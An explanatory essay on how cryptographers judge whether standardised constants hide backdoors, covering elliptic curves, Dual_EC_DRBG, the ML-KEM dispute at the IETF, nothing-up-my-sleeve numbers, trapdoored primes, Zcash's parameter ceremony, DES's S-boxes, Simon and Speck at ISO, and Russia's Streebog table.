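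Distrust was only one reason to switch, and probably not the strongest. On Curve25519, a simple program can multiply a point using the same steps for every bit of the secret number. The textbook method for P-256 performs an extra addition only for certain patterns of bits, so someone who measures the running time can learn about the secret. Programmers can avoid this with care, but often they haven't. Bernstein and Lange list more than a dozen failures in real software and devices, including a timing flaw with the NIST curves that Firefox's developers disclosed in 2023. All the known damage has come from mistakes of this kind rather than from a rigged constant. Bernstein's first software for Curve25519 also ran more than twice as fast as previous results for P-256.

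The change is clearest in how browsers and servers agree on keys. Preuß Mattsson (2025) wrote that the internet company Cloudflare was reporting about 50 percent adoption of a new quantum-resistant method, mostly in a form that includes Curve25519. But web certificates still mostly rely on older systems, including P-256 and P-384, and Koblitz and Menezes saw no noticeable decline in the use of elliptic curves in general after 2013.

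NIST was slow to approve alternatives to its original curves. It called for a new generation of curves in 2015, according to the timeline in *Evaluation of Computational Approaches of Short Weierstrass Elliptic Curves for Cryptography* (Abhishek and Raj, 2021). In 2019 it proposed adding some, but said it knew of no weakness in the old ones "when they are implemented correctly". In February 2023, about 17 years after Bernstein's paper, it approved Ed25519, a signature method built on a curve equivalent to Curve25519. It has been slower to approve the curve for key agreement, and an internet standard from August 2026 still offers P-256 to users who need every part of the exchange to be federally approved.

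### The dispute over post-quantum encryption

A large quantum computer would break all of these curves, regardless of how their constants were chosen. No existing machine can do this. The Quantum Insider's *15-Bit ECC Key Broken on Quantum Hardware Wins Q-Day Prize* (April 2026) reported the largest break so far, of a key with only 32,767 possibilities. However, estimates of the quantum computing resources needed to break a 256-bit key have fallen sharply.

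The NSA's first big public move on this subject, in August 2015, made people suspicious. It advised organisations that had not yet adopted elliptic curves to save their money for quantum-resistant methods, and it dropped P-256 from its recommended list while keeping P-384. Koblitz and Menezes reviewed the theories that followed. One was that the NSA had found a faster attack on all elliptic curves. Another was that it could break the quantum-resistant methods and wanted the public to adopt them quickly. They thought the second unlikely because rivals would soon find the same attack and use it against Americans.

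NIST published its main replacement, ML-KEM, in August 2024 after a public competition. ML-KEM has no fixed constants like P and Q, because each key comes with a fresh random seed that generates the large table of numbers it uses. Mathematicians have studied the kind of problem it relies on for less time than elliptic curves, and might yet find a weakness. Many engineers therefore prefer hybrid encryption, which combines the results of ML-KEM and an elliptic curve exchange into one key, so that an attacker has to break both.

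The dispute is over whether the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, should also publish a specification for using ML-KEM alone, without a second layer. The NSA's procurement rules for national security systems favour this option, and critics see the agency's influence behind the proposal. One mailing-list thread has a subject line accusing the NSA of "stuffing" the IETF's groups with supporters. Someone in that thread objected that the proposal had seen no uptake. Williams (2025), in *NSA up to their old tricks*, replied that this hardly mattered, since the NSA can impose its rules on any vendor that wants government contracts. The certification rule for Dual_EC_DRBG worked in much the same way.

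Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, argued that the second layer adds only 32 bytes and less than a millisecond. The byte count is right for Curve25519, which adds 32 bytes to the 1,184 that a browser sends for ML-KEM. In the same thread, Dukhovni (2026) defended publication because it would give people who choose ML-KEM alone a stable description of how to use it. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group, which writes the Wi-Fi standards, also wanted such a description, and its *Liaison communication to IETF regarding draft-ietf-tls-mlkem* (2026) supported publication.

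Chairs of IETF working groups judge whether there is "rough consensus" rather than holding formal votes, and in this case they had to ask three times. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, reports that the chairs found no consensus in December 2025 but declared one in July 2026, estimating support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and experts. Bernstein and Lange remained opposed. A European Commission official asked for the numbers and method behind the decision, but the chairs declined to release any further analysis. Ivezic thinks their decision was defensible but that they should have explained publicly how they counted.

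The IETF has now approved both specifications. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026) defines three hybrids. The IETF marks the one with Curve25519 as recommended and leaves the two with P-256 and P-384 unmarked. The ML-KEM-only document, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), was awaiting publication in early November. It is informational and also lacks the mark, which means only that the IETF takes no position on the method. Lange worries that buyers will take any published IETF document for an endorsement.

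The critics argue that a hybrid adds so little overhead that nobody needs to settle whether ML-KEM is broken or whether the NSA sabotaged it, and they don't claim either. That seems right for most users. The same argument applies to a possible weakness in P-256, since ML-KEM would still protect the connection.

Both documents briefly discuss Dual_EC_DRBG. In ML-KEM, the server encrypts a random value that the other side recovers exactly. If the server's generator had a trapdoor, anyone who knew it could connect, read 32 bytes of raw output and work out the generator's state. Jacob Appelbaum pointed out this risk during the dispute, and both specifications now warn of it and cite the 2014 attacks on TLS. The academic designers of ML-KEM originally hashed the value before encrypting it, as a precaution. NIST removed that step from the final standard because its rules already require an approved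 random number generator, but Dual_EC_DRBG was itself approved for eight years.

China has chosen not to rely on NIST's competition for quantum-resistant algorithms. In February 2025 its Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited researchers worldwide to propose algorithms for separate Chinese standards. Some Western observers suspected that fear of American backdoors was one motive, but a wish for technological independence would explain the decision equally well.

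## Nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers and what they can prove

Brainpool followed an old custom when it took its seeds from pi and e. Ciphers and hash functions often need constants with no particular pattern, and almost any value would do. Arbitrary digits make readers wonder where they came from, so designers use the digits of a well-known number instead. Cryptographers call the result a nothing-up-my-sleeve number, after the magician who shows the audience an empty sleeve. How much it proves depends on the kind of flaw the designer might want to hide and on how many other well-known numbers the designer could have chosen.

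### Constants from square roots and cube roots

The hash function SHA-1 takes four constants from the square roots of 2, 3, 5 and 10. Its designers multiplied each root by 2^30 and dropped the fraction. For 2 this gives 1,518,500,249, which anyone can check on a calculator. SHA-256, from the newer SHA-2 family, uses the cube roots of prime numbers. It drops the whole-number part of each root and multiplies the rest by 2^32, so the cube root of 2 (1.2599...) gives 1,116,352,408. MD5, an older hash function, uses the sines of the numbers from 1 to 64, and the cipher ARIA uses 1/π.

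These designs follow no common rule. One takes square roots and another cube roots, one keeps the whole-number part and another drops it, and SHA-1's list includes 10 but not 7. There is no sign that these inconsistencies do harm. But the public accepted all of these constants without complaint, as *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015) pointed out, and a dishonest designer could exploit that tolerance.

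### The BADA55 study

Their paper is a satire written as advice to a saboteur called Jerry, the character who later prompted Solinas's email. Jerry publishes a curve E, a point P and supporting data S, such as a seed. The public then applies an acceptance test, A(E,P,S), which equals 1 if people would accept the curve and point given S. The test includes mathematical checks against known attacks, but it also depends on which explanations people find reassuring.

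Jerry secretly knows an attack that works on a fraction ε of the curves that pass every known check. Jerry's chance of finding one of these weak curves depends on how many acceptable curves Jerry can try.

Nobody can measure ε for a secret attack. As a guide, the researchers calculated how often known attacks succeed against curves not chosen to resist them. The rates ranged from about one curve in 16 to one in 30 million, and the rare class of weak curves that became public in 1997 makes up less than one in 2^100.

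The researchers had no secret attack, so as a stand-in they called a curve "weak" if a coefficient contained the hexadecimal digits BADA55. The digits don't affect security, but a curve containing them is as hard to find by chance as one with a real weakness of the same rarity. The team then tried to produce such curves under increasingly strict rules.

Chinese and French government agencies published curves in 2010 and 2011 without saying where the numbers came from. With the same freedom, the team wrote BADA55 into a coefficient and counted upwards. After 1,131 steps, which took 78 minutes on one processor core, they had a curve that passed every known check.

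**Hashed seeds.** Here the coefficient must be the hash of a published seed, as with the NIST curves. The team wanted it to begin with the eight digits BADA55EC, which happens on average once in 2^32 tries. Only about one curve in 2^15 passes the strictest known checks, so they expected to try around 2^47 seeds. A cluster of 41 graphics cards, each computing 170 million hashes a second, found a 256-bit curve within seven hours, and its seed looks as random as any other.

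**Constants of natural origin.** Under Brainpool's rule, the designer hashes digits of e and counts upwards until a curve passes. This leaves no seed to choose, but the designer still writes the procedure. The team listed the variations they thought people would accept:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Starting constant, such as pi, e, √2 or cos(1) | 17 |
| The constant or its reciprocal | About 2 |
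| Which bits to take, and how to round them | About 3 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of the counter | 9 |
| Length of the hash input | 6 |
| Byte order | 2 |
| How to get two coefficients from one seed | 8 |

Multiplying these together gives roughly 900,000 procedures, and the team puts the total at about 2^20, or a million. BADA55 should appear in the first coefficient about once in 2^17 tries, so several of the procedures produced it. The team presented one that starts from cos(1), uses the newest standard hash function, and reads as simpler and more natural than Brainpool's. They also published a second, starting from e, as evidence that they had chosen the digits in advance.

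Bernstein and colleagues report that people who see one procedure for generating constants find it very hard to imagine a million others. Deriving a constant from the number e is also reassuring only if someone repeats the calculation. The researchers found that most of Brainpool's published curves had not come from the procedure in Brainpool's standard. A later internet document gave a procedure that does produce them, but the researchers could find no public mention of the discrepancy.

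In 2014 Microsoft researchers proposed skipping the hash function and taking the smallest coefficient that passes the checks. They called the results "Nothing Up My Sleeve" curves. But a designer can still decide what "smallest" means, which primes to consider and which checks to apply. The BADA55 team counted 294,912 combinations from 4 security levels, 8 sizes and 8 shapes of prime, 24 types of curve and several smaller options. They only counted these combinations and could not demonstrate manipulation by putting BADA55 in a coefficient, as they had before, because the coefficients are too small to contain it.

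The last rule, which is the usual argument for Curve25519, accepts only the fastest secure curve. The team estimated that fewer than 80 primes are fast enough to compete. With 12 versions of the security requirements, that leaves fewer than 960 possible curves.

By these counts, a designer could target a weakness that affects one curve in a million under Brainpool-like rules, or one in a hundred thousand under Microsoft's. The researchers knew of no proposal that leaves exactly one curve. Their counts depend on their own judgment of what the public would accept, which nobody has surveyed, but they left out some obvious choices open to a designer. Letting the designer also vary the prime would raise the Brainpool count above 2^30, or about a billion. The cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson later posted a short program that generates close to two million nothing-up-my-sleeve constants. None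 of this is evidence that Brainpool or Microsoft cheated, and the researchers don't claim they did.

### The odds of success

Suppose a designer can try N acceptable curves. Each has a chance of 1 − ε of not being weak, so the chance that none of them is weak is (1 − ε)^N. The designer therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − ε)^N

With a million variants and a one-in-a-million weakness, this is about 63 percent. The table gives the result for the other counts:

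| Rule | N | ε = 1 in 100,000 | ε = 1 in a million | ε = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 960 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Minimal | 294,912 | 95% | 26% | 0.03% |
| Natural constants | 1 million | Over 99.9% | 63% | 0.1% |
| Natural constants and a free choice of prime | 1 billion | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

An honest designer can also get a weak curve, but only with probability ε. For a one-in-a-million weakness, a rule could allow at most about 10,000 variants if a dishonest designer's chance is to stay below 1 percent. If the designer can choose seeds freely, only computing power limits N. The cluster covered roughly four billion acceptable curves in seven hours.

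The formula assumes that weak curves are scattered at random among the acceptable ones. If the weakness is linked to a feature that the rule selects for, such as a convenient shape of prime, the designer may not need to search at all.

### A prime with a hidden trapdoor

A designer who builds a trapdoor into a constant doesn't need the luck required to find a weak curve by searching. Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this for the large prime numbers used in older systems in *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*.

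The systems are Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which two parties agree on a key, and the signature method DSA. Users share a prime p and a number g. Each user picks a secret x and publishes g^x modulo p, so an attacker has to solve a discrete logarithm problem to find x. The best general method for doing this, the number field sieve, begins with two polynomials that share a root modulo p. The sieve runs much faster if one polynomial has unusually small coefficients, but for most primes nobody can find such a pair.

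The mathematician Daniel Gordon showed in 1992 that a designer can start from the polynomials instead:

1. Pick seven small coefficients, f0 to f6.
2. Pick two large numbers, a and b.
3. Compute p = f6·a^6 + f5·a^5·b + ... + f0·b^6.
4. If p is not prime or fails another requirement, start again.
5. Publish p and keep everything else secret.

A toy version uses three coefficients, and squares instead of sixth powers. With coefficients 2, 1 and 3, and with a = 8 and b = 7, it gives 2·64 + 56 + 3·49 = 331, which is prime, and a reader who sees only 331 can't tell how the designer made it.

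Fried and colleagues used coefficients below about 2,000 in size and values of a and b with 51 digits each. Finding a suitable 1024-bit prime took 12 core-hours. They then ran the sieve, which took about two months and 400 core-years on academic computers. An attacker needs to run this step only once per prime. Afterwards, they could compute any individual logarithm in 80 minutes on up to 500 cores, which they demonstrated on the number formed by the first 308 digits of pi.

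For comparison, other researchers needed about 5,000 core-years that same year for an ordinary prime of only 768 bits. Estimates for an ordinary 1024-bit prime put the cost of the special hardware required at hundreds of millions of dollars.

To look for the trapdoor, an outsider would have to guess the small polynomial. They could easily test one guess by computing the polynomial's roots modulo p and checking whether any root is a ratio of two fairly small numbers. But there are more than 2^80 polynomials of this size, and each test takes longer than one step of an ordinary attack on the system, which needs about 2^80 steps. Searching for the trapdoor therefore takes more work than breaking the encryption without it.

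In 1992, most experts on a conference panel thought such a trapdoor would be hard to hide. The primes proposed at the time had 512 bits, which left too few polynomials to choose from. Longer primes made the system harder for everyone else to break, but they also made it easier for a dishonest designer to hide a trapdoor.

The DSA standard recommends deriving primes from a published seed but does not require publication, and Fried and colleagues found that hardly anyone publishes the seed. In 2015, 37 percent of the million most popular websites supported the same 1024-bit prime, which came with the Apache web server and had no seed. The researchers searched more than two million primes from real systems for badly hidden trapdoors. They found only a few primes whose special form was already obvious, but a well-hidden trapdoor would have escaped the search. The danger is smaller with the 2048-bit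 primes that NIST has recommended since 2010, because the same attack would take about 16 million times as much work.

### What a natural constant rules out

Standards for VPNs and remote logins have long used primes derived from pi, and the current version of TLS uses primes derived from e. These give very good protection against Gordon's trapdoor. At most about 2^420 primes have the kind of trapdoor that Fried and colleagues built, out of roughly 2^1013 primes of that length. Even a designer who tried a billion variations on pi would have no realistic chance of finding one.

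The same is true of Dual_EC_DRBG. If the NSA had obtained Q by hashing the digits of e, being able to choose among a million hashing procedures would hardly have helped it learn d. Even an unexplained seed would have given the same protection, provided Q really was its hash.

A nothing-up-my-sleeve number is therefore strong evidence against a trapdoor that the designer has to build into the constant, but much weaker evidence against a flaw common enough to find by trying alternatives, which is the main worry about elliptic curves. The method works only where the value of the constant doesn't otherwise matter. For example, a valve's failure rate in an AI world model has to match real valves, so it can't come from the digits of pi.

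### Fully determined rules

One remedy is to write rules that leave the designer nothing to choose. Baignères (2016), in *The importance of rigidity in cryptographic standards*, used the scale from Bernstein and Lange's SafeCurves site, which runs from "fully rigid" to "trivially manipulatable". He placed Curve25519 near the top and Dual_EC_DRBG at the bottom, while conceding that such ratings are subjective. In his account, a designer starts with every possible parameter, removes those open to known attacks, and then the slow ones. Sometimes a single candidate remains, which makes the design rigid, but often many do.

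Speed is a good tie-breaker between curves because outsiders can measure it, and a rival can disprove a false claim that a curve is the fastest by presenting a faster one. But someone still has to decide first which security requirements a curve must meet.

### Randomness drawn after the rules are frozen

If many candidates remain, the designers can let chance decide, as long as they publish the complete procedure before anyone knows the outcome. They then get only one try, so N is 1. The French company CryptoExperts did this in early 2016 to produce what it called the Million Dollar Curve. CryptoExperts' *An elliptic curve everyone can trust* gives the timetable:

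- **27 January:** the company published the design, including the security requirements.
- **29 January:** it published an ordered list of 260 future lottery draws from around the world, with the program that would turn the results into a seed.
- **1 to 15 February:** the lotteries took place and the company collected the results.
- **15 February:** it ran the program and published the seed, from which anyone could compute the curve.

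It also posted a hash of each document in places it didn't control, including Twitter and the Bitcoin ledger, so it couldn't change the text later without anyone noticing. The program followed a rule for missing draws, which was to skip them. Five draws didn't happen on the listed dates, four of them probably because of the Brazilian Carnival.

The procedure must be written before the draws it uses. CryptoExperts had earlier published a practice version, the Three Cents Curve, based on draws from October 2015, and warned people not to use it. The company had written the procedure that December, when it already knew the results, so it could have adjusted the rules until they gave a weak curve. The finished files would look much the same whether or not it had done so.

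People disagree about which source of randomness to trust. In *Trap Me If You Can*, Baignères, Delerablée and colleagues (2015) predicted that their source, lottery draws from several countries, would be criticized like every earlier one, and it was. Bernstein (2016), in a mailing-list message titled *Million Dollar Curve*, pointed to an insider at an American lottery who had secretly installed software on the computer that generated its random numbers and won $14.3 million. CryptoExperts replied that rigging one lottery for money does little harm, and that to control the seed an attacker would have to rig the last draws in several countries after seeing all the others.

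Baignères noted problems with other sources too: wealthy traders might move stock prices, forecasters can partly predict the weather, and people can delete tweets. *A random zoo* (Lenstra and Wesolowski, 2015) proposes a hash function that is deliberately slow to compute but quick to check. The system collects tweets and a webcam picture of a car park, then starts the slow calculation. Anyone can contribute a tweet, but nobody can work out in time which tweet would produce the result they want. A more recent method, from researchers including NIST physicist Gautam Kavuri, lets outsiders verify that nobody has tampered with the process, according to Science News' *There's no cheating this random number generator*. This would remove much of the need to trust whoever runs it.

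Good randomness does not help if the procedure is dishonest. In a reply to Bernstein in *Million Dollar Curve*, Maxwell (2016) sketched a scheme in which several respected people each reveal a secret number at the end. He saw two main ways to cheat. The designers could write rules that favour certain outcomes, or a participant who disliked the result could claim to have lost their number. He thought it better to avoid such constants altogether, partly because people would never stop arguing about how to choose them.

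### Zcash's parameter ceremony

Some constants, such as the product of two large secret primes, can't come from pi or a lottery because they have to contain a secret relationship. Baignères noticed that the 2004 draft of X9.82 contained a second suspicious generator, Micali-Schnorr. The draft supplied default products of this kind but not their primes, which whoever made the products would have known. He did not show that knowing the primes would break the generator.

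The cryptocurrency Zcash had to deal with this problem openly. It hides the details of a payment behind a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that the payment is valid without revealing anything else. In the version that launched in 2016, creating and checking these proofs required public parameters derived from secret numbers, which the developers called "toxic waste". Anyone who learned these numbers could forge proofs and create unlimited counterfeit money, and nobody would notice because Zcash hides the amounts.

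They split the work so that no single person ever held a complete secret. *Trusted setup*, an online explanation, describes the basic steps, which also work on the small curve from the earlier example:

1. The first participant multiplies Q = (5,1) by a secret number, 3, and passes on (10,6).
2. The second multiplies this by another secret number, 5, and passes on (3,16).
3. The third multiplies by 2 and publishes the final point, (13,10).

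The overall secret is 3 × 5 × 2 = 30. On a full-sized curve, if the second participant erases their number, the other two can't recover the overall secret even by working together. One honest participant is enough to protect the secret, so anyone who takes part and erases their own number doesn't need to trust the rest.

Six people in six places carried out the ceremony in October 2016. Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* describes their precautions. Each participant bought a new computer, removed its wireless hardware before switching it on, and never connected it to a network. They carried messages to and from it on write-once discs, which kept a permanent record of everything passed between the machines. One participant was Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer whom Zcash invited because he had been sceptical of the ceremony. Another, who used the pseudonym John Dobbertin, was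 Edward Snowden, whose role became public in 2022.

Zooko Wilcox, who led the company, acknowledged that none of this could convince a determined doubter. All six could have colluded and staged the evidence, including the videos. Wilcox had chosen people he trusted, but strangers had little reason to trust them. Letting doubters take part partly addresses this problem. Electric Coin Company's *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol* describes a later method that allows any number of participants and still needs only one to be honest.

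### Flaws that a ceremony does not prevent

The ceremony may well have gone perfectly, but Zcash was still open to counterfeiting. In March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company, found that the published recipe for the parameters, which the six participants had followed faithfully, produced extra elements that the system didn't need. With them, someone could turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another. According to Sophos' *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019), these elements were in the ceremony's public transcript, so anyone who understood the flaw could have used them.

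The team told very few people, as Fortune (2019) reported, and kept the flaw secret until after an upgrade fixed it that October. Secrecy probably protected users in this case, but it also meant that for months people relied on parameters that a few insiders knew were unsafe.

A similar failure came to light in 2026 in Orchard, a newer part of Zcash whose proofs need no ceremony. The rules that each proof had to satisfy left out a necessary check, so false inputs to a point multiplication could pass. The security engineer Taylor Hornby found the flaw on 29 May with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model that Anthropic had released the day before. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, write that the flaw had been there since May 2022, despite years of review by leading cryptographers. They think it unlikely that anyone exploited it, but cryptography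 alone can't show whether anyone did.

Reviewers from the company zkSecurity have since written a machine-checked proof that the repaired rules match Zcash's written specification. The proof is much stronger evidence than another manual review, though it would not reveal a mistake in the specification itself.

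## State-designed ciphers examined by other countries

The substitution tables in many ciphers have to meet several mathematical conditions at once, so designers can't simply take them from the digits of pi. They have to choose the tables, and outsiders then have to judge the choice. States have more than once asked others to trust a cipher without explaining how they designed it. The best-documented cases are the American cipher DES, the NSA's later ciphers Simon and Speck, and the Russian standards Streebog and Kuznyechik.

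### How DES works and what its critics feared

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS), later NIST, invited proposals for a cipher to protect unclassified data and asked the NSA to help assess them. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, NBS received no suitable proposal until IBM answered a second call in 1974. IBM had been working on encrypting cash machine messages. Its cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

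DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a key of 56 bits. It splits the 64 bits into two halves and goes through these steps 16 times:

1. Stretch the right half from 32 bits to 48 by using some of them twice.
2. XOR the result with 48 bits of the key.
3. Cut it into eight groups of six bits and look up each group in its own fixed table, which gives four bits in return.
4. Shuffle the resulting 32 bits, XOR them with the left half, and swap the halves.

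Every step except the third, which uses the tables, only copies, moves or XORs bits. If the tables did only that too, an attacker could find the key by solving simple equations, so the security of DES depends on the 512 numbers in the tables.

NBS published the numbers in the DES tables, but nobody explained them. At a workshop in September 1976, Walter Tuchman of IBM said that his team had inadvertently used classified design principles and that the NSA had asked it to keep them secret (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977, *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*). John Scantlin, whose company wanted to use DES for large money transfers, replied, "We feel we know how the algorithm works, but not why it works." He feared that the tables hid a trapdoor. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, thought the NSA had a vested interest in a weak cipher and considered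 the key too short.

Some participants wanted random tables. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, asked why IBM hadn't picked them out of a hat. Someone also suggested XORing together tables chosen by NBS, IBM and an engineers' association, so that no single party would control the result. Morris, of Bell Labs, objected that well-designed tables must be better than random ones, although the secrecy shocked him too. Most participants accepted IBM's assurance that the structure made DES stronger, but they had no good way to check it.

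### The secret attack behind the tables

The explanation came out about 15 years later, after the Israeli cryptographers Biham and Shamir rediscovered the attack that the tables were meant to stop. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) describes their method, which follows pairs of messages through the cipher. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in particular bits and has both encrypted with the same key. XORing two numbers with the same key doesn't change the difference between them, so the attacker can track that difference without knowing the key.

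The tables are the only obstacle to predicting how a difference between two inputs changes as it passes through the cipher. The first table in DES turns the input 010011 into 0110 and the input 100111 into 0010. The inputs differ by 110100 and the outputs by 0100. Of the 32 pairs of inputs that differ by 110100, none produce half of the 16 possible output differences, and eight produce the difference 0010, where an even spread would give two. An attacker who predicts 0010 is therefore right a quarter of the time. A chain of such predictions gives a likely difference near the end of the cipher. When an encrypted pair matches it, the attacker can work out some bits of the key.

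IBM's team had known of this method by 1974 and called it the "T attack". Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, published the rules for the tables in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994). One rule allows no output difference to occur more than eight times in 32, the limit reached in the example above. Others force a difference to spread to several tables, so that more chance events have to go the attacker's way. Even the best pattern survives two rounds only about once in 234 tries. Repeating it six times to cover 12 rounds succeeds about once in 2^47 tries. Biham and Shamir therefore needed about 2^47 messages of their own choosing, all encrypted with the victim's key. That is more than a million gigabytes of data, which made the attack impractical.

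Biham and Shamir found that DES with random tables was "very easy to break". Even rearranging the eight existing tables could cut the number of messages needed to break it to 2^38, and changing a single entry could also weaken the cipher. The people who asked for random tables in 1976, as protection against the NSA, were therefore asking for a much weaker cipher. The suggestion to combine three parties' tables would probably have done the same damage, because XORing unrelated tables destroys the carefully chosen properties of each. Combining contributions works for a secret number, as in the Zcash ceremony, because any value is as good as another.

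Coppersmith wrote that publishing the rules would have revealed the attack, which was useful against many other ciphers, and deprived the United States of an advantage over other countries. This is believable, since Biham and Shamir used the same method to break the Japanese cipher FEAL-8 with about 128 chosen messages. Coppersmith helped design DES and admitted to strong opinions about it, but anyone can check the published tables against his rules.

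Accounts agree that the tables were strengthened but differ on who did it. Coppersmith credits IBM, and Tuchman told the workshop that the published cipher was exactly what IBM had submitted. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), which reported on a 1977 staff investigation, said that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the tables and had not tampered with the design. But in 2011 Richard George, the NSA official who later defended Dual_EC_DRBG, said of the tables, "We had to change the S-boxes," according to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). He added that the NSA made them stronger and put in no backdoor.

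The rules also do not prove that the NSA withheld nothing. In the early 1990s the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui found another attack on DES, which needs roughly a tenth as much data and works with any messages whose content the attacker knows. Coppersmith described a stricter rule that would have given more protection but that, as far as he could remember, IBM had not used. The NSA may not have known of Matsui's attack, or it may have known and said nothing. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether their own attack was the strongest his team had known of, he refused to answer.

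### A weakness in plain sight

The critics were right about the key. The Senate staff found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". NSA records released decades later show that the agency wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that it and IBM compromised on 56.

The length of the DES key was public, so the dispute was over the cost of a machine that could try every key. Whitfield Diffie and Hellman estimated that a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, would cost $20 million and finish in about a day. Tuchman thought it would cost ten times as much. An earlier NBS workshop had estimated $72 million or more for a machine ready in 1990. Most of the scientists whom the Senate staff consulted expected DES to protect unclassified data for at least five to ten years.

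That forecast was correct, but people kept using DES for much longer. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. George said that nobody evaluating the cipher in the 1970s had expected it to last so long, so the standard did not provide for a longer key.

A short key also differs from a trapdoor because anyone who can afford the machine can exploit it. In 1977 this probably favoured the NSA, but the advantage shrinks every year as computers get cheaper. The agency had another reason to support the standard, because its officials thought a single influential cipher might drive out competing ones and leave them with fewer systems to worry about.

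### Simon and Speck at ISO

The NSA published Simon and Speck in June 2013, less than three months before the newspaper reports about Dual_EC_DRBG. Both are lightweight ciphers for small devices with little computing power, and neither contains a substitution table. Each repeats a few simple operations in rounds, and the number of rounds was the choice that needed explaining. Extra rounds make a cipher slower but harder to break. Cryptographers measure the safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds and calculating what share of the full cipher's rounds the attacks don't reach.

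In late 2014 the United States proposed adding both ciphers to an international standard on lightweight encryption, which already included PRESENT and CLEFIA. A joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) handled the proposal. The NSA said that adoption would help the Department of Defense buy secure equipment on the commercial market. Two members of the design team became the project's editors, which made them responsible for answering objections to their own ciphers.

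Only four countries replied to the first consultation. The United States and Russia were in favour, and Germany and Norway were against. Reuters later reported that experts from Japan and Israel also had doubts, which means that much of the resistance came from US allies. Russia had a reason to want a lenient committee, because it was seeking approval for ciphers it had not explained either, but nobody has shown that this decided its position.

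The doubters wanted a design rationale, a document in which the designers explain which attacks they tried and why they chose the final design. ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* calls providing one mandatory best practice. But at a meeting in India in October 2015, one of the designers argued that this wasn't their job. Participants also recall that an NSA representative who had worked on standardising Dual_EC_DRBG called that episode the elephant in the room, said the agency had apologised, and thought it was time to move on. The minutes don't mention the exchange.

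The designers finally released a rationale in 2017, after losing a vote. In it they mostly summarised attacks that academics had already published, and they claimed a safety margin of about 30 percent on average and more than 25 percent in every case. Delegates tried to reproduce these figures from the document.

Simon with 128-bit blocks and keys has 68 rounds. The document said that an attacker could follow one kind of statistical pattern through 37 rounds, and that combining several patterns could increase this number by 50 percent. That makes about 56 rounds and leaves a margin of 12, or 18 percent, before counting the extra rounds that attackers can usually add at each end. The delegates calculated that no version of Speck had a margin above 18.2 percent. The designers replied that 50 percent had been a very cautious upper limit and changed it to 25, which leaves 22 of Simon's 68 rounds,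 or 32 percent. Whether the margin was thin or comfortable therefore depended on an estimate that outsiders could not reproduce.

At the next meeting, in Berlin, the editors said that any native English speaker would have understood the original text, and declined to explain it to the others. They also refused to say whether the NSA had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later found, or whether it knew of any more. The NSA partly answered this in a paper for the committee, where it attested that it was "not aware of any cryptanalytic technique" that would let anyone exploit the ciphers. That statement would still be true if the NSA knew of an attack that worked on slightly fewer than the full number of rounds.

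Adoption required consensus. If consensus was in doubt, the chairs could accept a two-thirds majority of the countries voting, not counting abstentions, provided that no important party maintained a substantial objection.

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Second draft, later in 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Third draft, early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

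As a concession between ballots, the editors dropped all versions with blocks shorter than 128 bits. The second draft passed the threshold, but the committee decided that the unanswered questions still counted as sustained opposition. In Wuhan in April 2018, eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted for another draft and four abstained, so the project ended. The committee wrote that there was not enough confidence in the ciphers, but that its decision was not a judgement on their security.

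The fullest account of these meetings comes from participants who criticised the NSA, and the editors might describe their own conduct more kindly, but the ballot results don't depend on anyone's recollection. In the first ballot, 26 countries abstained, many probably because they had nobody qualified to assess a cipher. Eight of the 49 countries objected, which was enough to hold up the draft. In 2003, by contrast, ISO delegates had accepted the American text that contained Dual_EC_DRBG. By 2015 everyone at the meetings knew that history, and some delegations included academic cryptographers who could check the numbers.

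One ISO committee's refusal of Simon and Speck didn't bind another. The committee responsible for automatic identification prepared two standards for using the ciphers in radio tags, the small chips that identify goods in shops and warehouses. ISO published them in November 2018, as NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* announced. The Simon standard, which ISO/IEC confirmed in April 2024, supports several block and key lengths, whereas the cancelled draft had ended up with only the longest block.

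### The hidden structure in Russia's table

Russia standardised the hash function Streebog in 2012 and the cipher Kuznyechik in 2015. Both use the same substitution table, which replaces each number from 0 to 255 with another. The designers published the table without saying how they made it. When cryptographers asked at conferences, the designers usually answered that they had picked it at random from some set of tables and had lost the program.

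In 2016, the French cryptographer Léo Perrin and his colleagues Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko showed that the table had a hidden structure, and they soon found a second way to describe it. *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (Perrin, 2019) presented a third, much simpler description, which Perrin called TKlog after TK26, the Russian committee responsible for the algorithms.

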